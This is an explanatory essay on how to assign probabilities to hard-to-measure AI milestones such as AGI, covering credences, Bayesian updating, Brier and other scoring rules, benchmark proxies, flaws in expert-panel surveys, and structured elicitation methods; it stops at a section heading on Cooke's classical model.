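# Estimating the Probability of AI Milestones That Are Hard to Measure

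## What a probability means when there are no frequencies

An AI milestone is a level of capability or effect that AI systems have not yet reached, and people try to forecast when they will. Some milestones, such as a given score on a fixed exam, are easy to check, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much harder. AGI usually means, roughly, an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, but researchers disagree about what would count. Government and company plans depend on when such a system might arrive, so they want to know how likely it is by a given year. The answers are probabilities, and it isn't obvious what they mean, since nobody can count how often AGI has arrived before.

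For example, will there be, by the end of 2039, a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour? This question shortens a definition from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The full definition requires the system to beat professionals' 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.2, though the product of two medians need not be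 any one expert's answer. What does someone claim by giving this event a probability of 0.2?

### Dice, cars and events that happen once

A probability has a clear meaning for a die. The six faces are alike, so each has a probability of 1/6, and anyone can check this by throwing the die a few thousand times. Car insurers have no such symmetry to rely on, so they use records. If 50 of 1,000 similar policies led to a claim last year, 5% is a sensible estimate for the next policy, and the insurer can check it against another thousand policies next year.

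For the 2039 system, we have neither symmetry nor records to go on. The years from now to 2039 will happen only once, and the system will either exist at the end of them or not, so 0.2 can't be a frequency. It is usually read as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the classic way to make that idea concrete is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the 2039 system exists and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at £20 has a credence of 0.2.

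This definition has known problems, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes. People can refuse to bet. They can also set a higher price for selling than for buying, which is one reason to represent belief by a set of probabilities (a credal set) instead of a single number. And the prize may lose its value if the event occurs. At the time of the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet on the end of the world that would have paid a million pounds. A ticket on AGI probably has a milder form of this problem, since it is hard to say what £100 would be worth in an economy where machines do the office work. The usual solution is to drop the actual bet and ask only what price the person considers fair.

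Betting can also test whether credences are consistent. Suppose someone's credence is 0.10 that the system arrives by the end of 2032, 0.15 that it arrives between 2033 and 2039, and 0.20 that it arrives by the end of 2039. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.25. A trader can sell this person tickets on the two shorter periods for £10 and £15, and buy from them a ticket on the whole span for £20. The person loses £5 whatever happens, because any payout they receive on a shorter period equals the payout they owe on the whole span. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it can't be made against someone whose credences obey the rules of probability.

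However, a person who assigns a milestone a probability of 0.01 and a person who assigns it 0.95 can both pass the consistency test, so the number has to be based on something other than consistency.

### Moving from a prior to a posterior

One place it can come from is an earlier number plus some evidence. The credence a person holds before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a credence of 0.2 becomes 1 to 4:

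posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that in 2028 an AI system runs the accounts of a mid-sized firm for a full year without human help. A forecaster thinks this was 60% likely if the 2039 system will be built and 20% likely if it won't. The Bayes factor is 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the posterior probability is 3/7, or about 0.43.

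Suppose a sceptic started at 0.02, which is odds of 1 to 49. The same evidence, with the same Bayes factor, raises the sceptic's odds to 3 to 49, or just under 0.06. Neither has made a mistake. To reach 0.43, the sceptic would need evidence with a combined Bayes factor of about 37. An insurer's claims data can easily supply that much, which is why two actuaries who start with different estimates tend to reach similar ones. AGI offers few relevant observations, and the Bayes factor is itself a judgement, because there is no record of past worlds, some with AGI and some without, that would show how often an AI system took over a firm's accounts first.

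Forecasters can change their probabilities a lot in response to evidence they consider strong. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how this changed their forecasts of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones working without AI. Before the estimate, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought 2027 likely, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their milestone is different from the 2039 system and may well come earlier. Someone with a lower prior, or less trust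 in METR's estimate, could change their forecast much less in response to the same news.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Even if any consistent set of credences is allowed, one forecaster can be better than another, partly because of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20%, about a fifth happen. Calibration is not enough by itself. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) pairs it with sharpness, or how concentrated the forecasts are. A forecaster who predicts Seattle's Fourth of July temperature every year by giving the spread of past temperatures will be calibrated but not much more useful than an almanac.

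A good score should take account of both, and it should leave forecasters no reason to shade their answers. This second worry led Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau to the formula that now bears his name. Some forecasters, he complained, were "playing the system": they worked out which forecast would score well and gave that one, whatever they thought the weather would do. The remedy in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was a squared penalty. In the form now standard for yes-or-no events the penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the same term for the non-event, so his scores run from 0 to 2.)

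Suppose a forecaster's true credence in the 2039 system is 0.2, and they are deciding what probability to state publicly. In their view, they have a 20% chance of receiving the first penalty in each row below and an 80% chance of receiving the second. The last column gives the expected penalty under a simpler rule, where the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y.

| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty, plain distance |
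|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | **0.16** | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Forecasters minimize their expected Brier penalty by reporting their true credence, whatever it is. If the true credence is q and the reported probability is p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the penalty were instead the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 20% would do best to report zero.

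A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true credence, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. The Brier score is one of many proper rules. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so which forecaster counts as more accurate can depend on the rule.

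Brier's example has ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Someone who knew in advance only that it would rain three times in ten, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. The gap is evidence of skill, though ten forecasts are not many.

One forecast is too few to show who is the better forecaster. Suppose one person gives the 2039 system a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.6, and the system arrives. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16. The second person may be the better forecaster, but 0.2 may still have been the better reading of the evidence in 2026, and we can't rerun history to find out. Any case for trusting a forecaster on this question therefore has to rest on how they did on other questions.

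### Randomness, ignorance and the choice of a comparison class

So far one number has covered both randomness in the world, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates the two with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. You know of only one star on the die, so the evidence supports a probability of no more than 1/6 that the next throw shows a star. But all three hidden faces could have stars too, so the evidence doesn't rule out 4/6. You might also estimate 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

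Lohn concludes that probability suits uncertainty about the throw but poorly suits uncertainty about the hidden faces, and that questions about AI catastrophe mostly involve the second kind. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. One number can cover both kinds of uncertainty, as a defender of credences would answer, but it then depends on what the person assumes about the hidden faces. Assuming they are like the visible ones gives 1/3, assuming each has an even chance of a star gives 5/12, and nothing you have seen of the die shows which assumption is right.

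The 2039 question looks similar to Lohn's cases. A little of the uncertainty resembles a throw of the die, such as whether a war will cut off the supply of chips. Most of it seems to be ignorance of facts that are already settled or soon will be, such as whether current AI training methods can be extended to every office job and how much the resulting systems would cost to run. Research can in principle reduce this ignorance, but it can't make a fair die predictable.

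An obvious way around this ignorance is to find similar past cases and count outcomes. This runs into the reference-class problem, which insurers already face. Suppose a 22-year-old with a clean record drives an old hatchback in a small village. The claim rate for 22-year-olds is high, the rate for village drivers is low, and the rate for 22-year-old village drivers of old hatchbacks with clean records comes from perhaps four people. Each class gives a different probability for the same driver, and narrowing the class to fit the driver better leaves less data. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) warns that people who treat probability as degree of belief don't escape this problem just by giving up frequencies. They still have to decide which past cases should guide their beliefs.

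The insurer can try several reference classes and see which best predicted last year's claims. For the 2039 system, the candidates might be technologies that experts once called imminent, ambitious goals that a scientific field set itself, or inventions that changed most occupations. These classes have very different success rates, and we can't test which is the right comparison because there has been no earlier AGI.

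### What is unusual about AI milestones

AI milestones of this kind combine three difficulties: no precedent, no agreed test and a long wait for the answer. Forecasters in other fields usually face them one at a time. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but everyone knew what would count as a landing. An actuary who prices a pension has to wait decades to see whether the estimate was right, but has tables of how long people live.

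The betting ticket and the Brier score both assume that someone can eventually say whether the event happened, but these milestones lack a test for that. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by letting a majority of its own panel decide, so its experts are, strictly, forecasting a future opinion of experts. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses a list of feats instead. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that list is too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The long wait for an outcome adds to the problem. Brier's colleagues were forecasting rain over six-hour periods, so they could soon learn from their mistakes. Someone who answers the 2039 question today may get no correction for thirteen years, and a penalty that distant gives them little reason to think hard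 now.

Without frequencies, people can still get a probability from five sources. The first is structured elicitation, a family of procedures for questioning specialists and combining their answers. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in a chapter for the OECD that it developed to fill in where data are sparse or missing. The second is forecasters with a track record, above all superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though how far that extends to unusual ones is still open. The third is markets and forecasting platforms, where the estimate is a price or a pooled prediction that changes as people trade or revise their forecasts. The fourth is the historical record, which an analyst can use by extending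 a measured trend or counting how often comparable efforts succeeded. The fifth is the interval-valued prior, where the analyst works out the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows instead of picking a single starting credence.

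## Turning a vague milestone into a question that can be answered

Whatever the source of a probability, someone first has to write the question and specify its resolution (the rule, body or measurement that will decide whether the event happened). This is hard even for ordinary news events. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, all due to resolve within about three months, and an expert forecaster checked 100 by hand. Three had no usable answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection that one relied on, and the permitted sources did not publish the data for the other two. The 2039 question has to remain answerable for thirteen years, and nobody publishes a statistic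 on whether AI outperforms professionals in every office job.

Question writers can get around this by pointing to a test score, a named judge or the vote of a panel.

### Test scores as stand-ins

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. People can resolve a question about a benchmark score, so a writer can use it as a proxy for a question they can't resolve. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The panel forecast when a system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. METR publishes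 its results, so we should know in a few years which group was closest.

To get from the proxy to the milestone, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

P(milestone) = P(proxy) × P(milestone if proxy) + P(no proxy) × P(milestone if no proxy)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a system will pass the eight-hour mark by 2039. They give the 2039 system a 20% chance of existing if that happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Their answer is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.18. Nearly all of it depends on the 20%, which no benchmark provides. Using the proxy replaces a vague question with a precise one, but it also requires a judgement about how the two are connected, which is as hard to make as answering the original question.

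The same AI model can get very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and passes back its moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments run by the ARC Prize Foundation, and humans can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day that September. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context.

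Suppose someone had asked in March whether any AI system would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Whether Astra's launch settles the question depends on which harness counts, which few people would have thought to specify in March. ARC Prize treats the lower of Astra's scores as the like-for-like one, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. Even on the higher score, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

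A high score is still evidence, and we can express its weight as a Bayes factor. If a high score is 90% likely when the milestone is near and 10% likely when it isn't, the factor is 9. Once companies start working towards a benchmark, a high score becomes likely either way. If the probabilities rise to 95% and 60%, the factor is only about 1.6. So a high score on a popular benchmark tends to be weaker evidence that the milestone is near.

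Benchmarks also can't reliably measure ability above a certain level. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Someone who wants a proxy closer to the 2039 system, such as a project that takes a professional three months, would need a test that METR doesn't yet have.

### A named judge

Another approach is to name a judge who will decide whether the milestone has been reached. A judge can allow for things that the question writer didn't foresee, such as a new kind of harness, and will nearly always produce an answer. But forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide.

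The companies that build AI systems know the most about them, but they also sell them. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. "Will OpenAI announce that it has built AGI by the end of 2027?" would be easy to resolve, but it is about what OpenAI says rather than what its systems can do. A forecaster could reasonably give the announcement a 60% probability and the 2039 system 20%.

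An AI system could also act as the judge. Bosse and colleagues gave their 1,499 questions to three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a fourth agent, built on a model from Anthropic, to break ties. The three disagreed on 131 questions. Measured against the human expert's answers, the four agents together were wrong about 5% of the time. The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. This may be good enough for court rulings and hurricanes, where the facts are on record. AGI is harder to judge, because people can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it counts, and because an AI judge in 2039 would be assessing systems like itself.

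### A panel vote, and the error in the LEAP report

A panel, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute uses for the 2039 system, reduces the influence of any one judge's interests and quirks. But experts disagree about the present as well as the future. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it could never be built. This group would have voted clearly that the system did not exist yet, but a panel drawn from different workplaces might have voted the other way.

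A subtler problem came up in the first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's recurring survey of AI experts. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. But the survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened.

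In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out the mismatch. The blogger titotal (2025) then showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, that the report had treated three questions as one, although a person could consistently give a different answer to each.

Start with someone whose credence in rapid progress is 23%. They expect the panel's verdict to be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Their probability that the verdict will be "rapid" is

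0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases where the panel is wrong. The assumption that the panel leans towards "rapid" isn't essential. If it is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is still 28%, because there is more room for false alarms when the event itself is unlikely.

LEAP's actual question asked for a share of people. titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 will say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will say it if not. The best answer depends on the scoring. Under squared error, which LEAP used, it is the probability-weighted average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panellists, or 37%. Under absolute error it is the median, which is 13 panellists, or 23%, because the lower number has a 77% chance. The post gives 20 panellists (35%) and 11 (20%). Those figures would be right if the lower number were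 11, so the 13 is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the argument.

| What the person is asked | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel's verdict to be "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will say "rapid"? (squared error) | 37% |
| What share of panellists will say "rapid"? (absolute error) | 23% |

The last row matches the first only by coincidence. Bouchard makes the same point with a volcano. If we ask forecasters what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted since today, any sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%, so we can't work out either forecaster's probability from their answer.

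The institute defended the design of the question. It said LEAP exists partly to find out whose forecasts are accurate, and nobody could score a direct question about progress because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, gave the example of Bob, a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him if he gets it right. Karger also objected that this one question had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that point.

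The argument about Bob is weaker. If he predicts a 50% chance that the panel will say "rapid", he may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will judge it correctly. Or he may think the panel answers at random. His forecast would be the same either way, so the post suggests asking each expert first for their own probability of rapid progress, and then for a prediction, which the institute can score, of what the panel will say.

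The institute corrected its wording. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. That describes the question accurately, but we still don't know what respondents had in mind when they answered. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted he had misread it, and others probably did too.

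The scenarios were also disputed. Bouchard complained that even "slow" progress included robots that unload dishwashers in some homes and AI that handles about half of freelance software jobs lasting eight hours, which left no natural option for someone who expected much less. One of the report's authors replied that "slow" would still be the best match for such a person, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If experts can't agree on whether a scenario is far-fetched or has already happened, the result of a vote in 2030 may depend as much on how they interpret the scenario as on what AI can do.

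The same arithmetic applies to the 2039 system. The estimate of roughly 0.2 is a probability that the panel will say the system exists, so it resembles the second row of the table. To recover a credence in the system itself, let v be the probability of a "yes" verdict, h the chance of a yes if the system exists, and f the chance of a yes if it doesn't. Then

credence = (v − f) / (h − f)

With v at 0.20, h at 0.90 and f at 0.05, the credence is about 0.18. If f is 0.15, it falls to 0.07. So a modest worry about an overenthusiastic panel can cut the estimate by more than half, and we can't tell from the survey answer alone how much the respondents worried about this.

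### How much the wording changes the answer

LEAP's experts may have answered different questions without noticing, but researchers can also change the wording on purpose to see whether the answers change. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this since 2016 in surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

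Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey taken | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
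|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The older dates for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round. In the first survey, in 2016, the date for all tasks was 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that the occupations question had already produced "strikingly later" estimates in that survey, and that the headline date didn't include them. All these forecasts assume that science continues without major disruption.

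An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. It is instead 56 years later. Differences between the two groups of respondents can't easily explain this, because the project sends most questions to a random fraction of its respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the groups should be alike apart from chance. This sampling also means that hardly any researchers need have contradicted themselves.

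The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. One guess is that "task" brings to mind something short and well defined, like translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind a nurse or a judge, with the trust and responsibility the job involves. The author who defended LEAP's question thought people could reasonably dispute that all tasks and all occupations are equivalent. But even if they differ, a gap of half a century is hard to justify. The gap is much narrower at low probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

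Definitions can also change when people cite the numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap from the 2023 survey but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The survey's definition is far more demanding because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader who relied on the review would find the gap much less surprising than it is.

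AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half of the respondents get fixed years ("how likely is this by 2039?") and half get fixed probabilities ("in what year will this become 20% likely?"), and each person keeps one form throughout. Someone with definite credences would give matching answers to both forms. If they think the milestone is 20% likely by 2039, they should name 2039 as the year it becomes 20% likely. But people who get fixed years have tended to give later forecasts. This may be because people choose cautious percentages when they are given a list of years, but assume the chance will reach 50% at some point when they are asked for the year that happens.

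Headline dates such as 2042 average the answers to the two forms, which hides the difference between them and doesn't show which answers are closer to what people believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey data and favors reporting a range over a median year. It suggests that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

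Estimates of very small probabilities seem to be even more sensitive to wording. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. When asked for odds of 1 in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The LEAP author who replied argued that this problem is specific to measuring low probabilities and separate from other wording effects. If that is right, the result is less relevant to the 2039 system, whose probability of roughly 20% is not especially low.

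The gap between tasks and occupations is more serious, because the full definition of the 2039 system refers to tasks within each occupation. A respondent who thinks mainly about tasks may give an earlier date than one who thinks mainly about occupations, even if they agree about the technology.

The AI Impacts figures are also a limited guide to expert opinion in 2026. Portfolio reports that the project sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10% response rate. It also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample came from. The answers were already more than 18 months old when they were published.

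### Rewarding honesty when the answer may never come

The Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome, and there won't be one if the panel dissolves in 2031 or can't agree. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pay people for honest answers by checking them only against other people's answers.

The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Suppose a panel has to say in 2039 whether the system exists. The procedure has three steps:

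1. Each panellist gives their own answer, yes or no, and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer.
2. Panellists earn points for the accuracy of their predictions.
3. They also earn points for their own answer if it turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. The score is ln(actual share / average predicted share), where the average is a geometric mean.

A yes earns a positive score if it was surprisingly common and a negative score if it was surprisingly rare. This favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 70% or 30% of the panel privately believe the system exists. A panellist who believes it exists is more likely to be in the first situation, so they raise its probability from 50% to 70%. They then expect 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the panel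 to answer yes. A panellist who thinks it doesn't exist expects 42%.

If the first situation is real and everyone answers honestly, the average predicted shares are about 53% for yes and 46% for no. A yes then scores ln(0.70/0.53) = 0.28 and a no scores ln(0.30/0.46) = −0.43. In the second situation the two scores swap. A panellist who privately thinks the system exists therefore expects to score 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.07 with an honest yes and −0.22 with a dishonest no. The majority has no built-in advantage, because an unpopular answer scores well if more panellists choose it than the panel predicted. For forecasts, the panellists could choose between probability bands instead of yes and no.

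The proof needs a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions and expect one another to be honest. Real panels only approximate this, but there is some evidence that the method works on people who have something to hide. John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on the honesty of their answers, as scored by the serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, against 0.6% of the others. The researchers couldn't check the confessions, but few people would falsely admit to fraud.

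An honest answer can still be wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two answers to look for the truth, by choosing whichever option was more popular than people had predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. But those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than the crowd expects. Across the questions they tested, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It works when some people know the answer and understand why others don't, so it may not help with AGI in 2039, where perhaps nobody knows the answer yet.

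Reciprocal scoring is simpler and designed for forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe it in *Reciprocal Scoring: A Method for Forecasting Unanswerable Questions* (2021). Researchers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. The other group is also trying to be accurate, and nobody knows its members' quirks, so a forecaster's best guess at its median should be their own best estimate of the truth. The researchers can pay everyone within weeks, even if the question is about 2039.

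In one study, people who worked under this rule were about as accurate on questions that did resolve as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes. In a second study, two separate teams of superforecasters used the rule to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly, and their estimates were similar. The first result is more useful here because two similar teams could agree by making the same mistakes, but the questions in the first study were much more ordinary than AGI.

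The main risk is that people will predict the other group's answers instead of the milestone. If the penalty is (p − m)², where m is the other group's median, a forecaster does best by reporting the value they expect m to have. Suppose an engineer who has seen an unreleased AI system gives the 2039 milestone a probability of 0.6, but expects the other group, who haven't seen it, to have a median of 0.2. If the engineer is right about the group, the penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.6 and zero for reporting 0.2. The rule therefore penalizes the engineer for using information that a forecast ought to contain. Forecasters could also converge on any number they all know, such as the median of last year's survey, without thinking about AI at all.

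The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard defended the panel question partly by citing this line of research. That defence is strongest when forecasters share most of their information and weakest when a few of them know something the rest don't, which may well be true of staff at the leading AI companies. Asking the engineer for a private credence as well as the predicted median, as titotal suggested for LEAP, would at least reveal the 0.6, but reciprocal scoring would not reward the engineer for stating it truthfully.

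## Structured elicitation from domain experts

Specialists are worth asking because they can know things that outsiders don't, as the engineer who has seen an unreleased AI system does. Whether the 2039 system will exist depends partly on whether current training methods work for jobs with no clear right answer, and on what it costs to run a large model all day. People who build AI systems know which obstacles are serious, and everyone else has to learn this from them, often after a delay.

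Knowing a field doesn't make someone good at stating probabilities about it. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and in a meeting they may defer to whoever is most senior. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) write in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that one person sometimes beats the group's average, but that age, experience and standing among colleagues rarely predict who will. Structured elicitation is meant to draw on experts' knowledge while limiting their biases. The organisers decide beforehand how to ask the questions, what the experts will see of one another's answers, and how to combine those answers into one result.

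Scientists have used structured elicitation for decades on questions they can't settle by experiment, including the hazards from the volcano on Montserrat during its long eruption. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, distinguish it sharply from mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping enough reply. By that standard, the AI Impacts surveys are not structured elicitation, even though specialists answer them.

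### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing, then writes an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high or low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers converge. The process is slow, with a three-round study taking three to four months according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

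The Delphi method seeks consensus without a meeting, and the organisers usually report the median or mean of the last round. Anonymity helps a junior researcher's argument count for as much as a famous professor's. But a panellist who learns that the median date is 2045 may move towards it just to avoid standing out, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that researchers have tested and refined mainly in ecology. Experts study the problem and make a private estimate, discuss one another's estimates, and then make a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. The organisers combine the final estimates by a formula, usually a plain average.

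In IDEA studies, experts often estimate each quantity in four steps. Suppose the quantity is the percentage of mainly non-physical occupations in which an AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional by the end of 2039. An expert gives the lowest plausible value (say 10%), the highest (95%) and a best estimate (50%), and then states how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two (80%). Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they give values for fixed percentiles.

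The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which goes furthest towards consensus. Its experts also start with private judgements and then discuss them in a workshop, but the group has to agree on a single probability distribution instead of averaging the results. Since people rarely abandon their own opinions during one workshop, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

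SHELF has experts discuss their reasoning, so it could make good use of an engineer with inside knowledge. If the engineer gives the milestone a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2, a plain average might stay close to 0.2, but a group that has heard the engineer's reasons might settle on 0.5. The group might also settle on 0.5 because the engineer is forceful, even if the engineer is wrong. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, list dominating personalities and halo effects among the drawbacks of putting experts in one room.

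### Cooke's classical model

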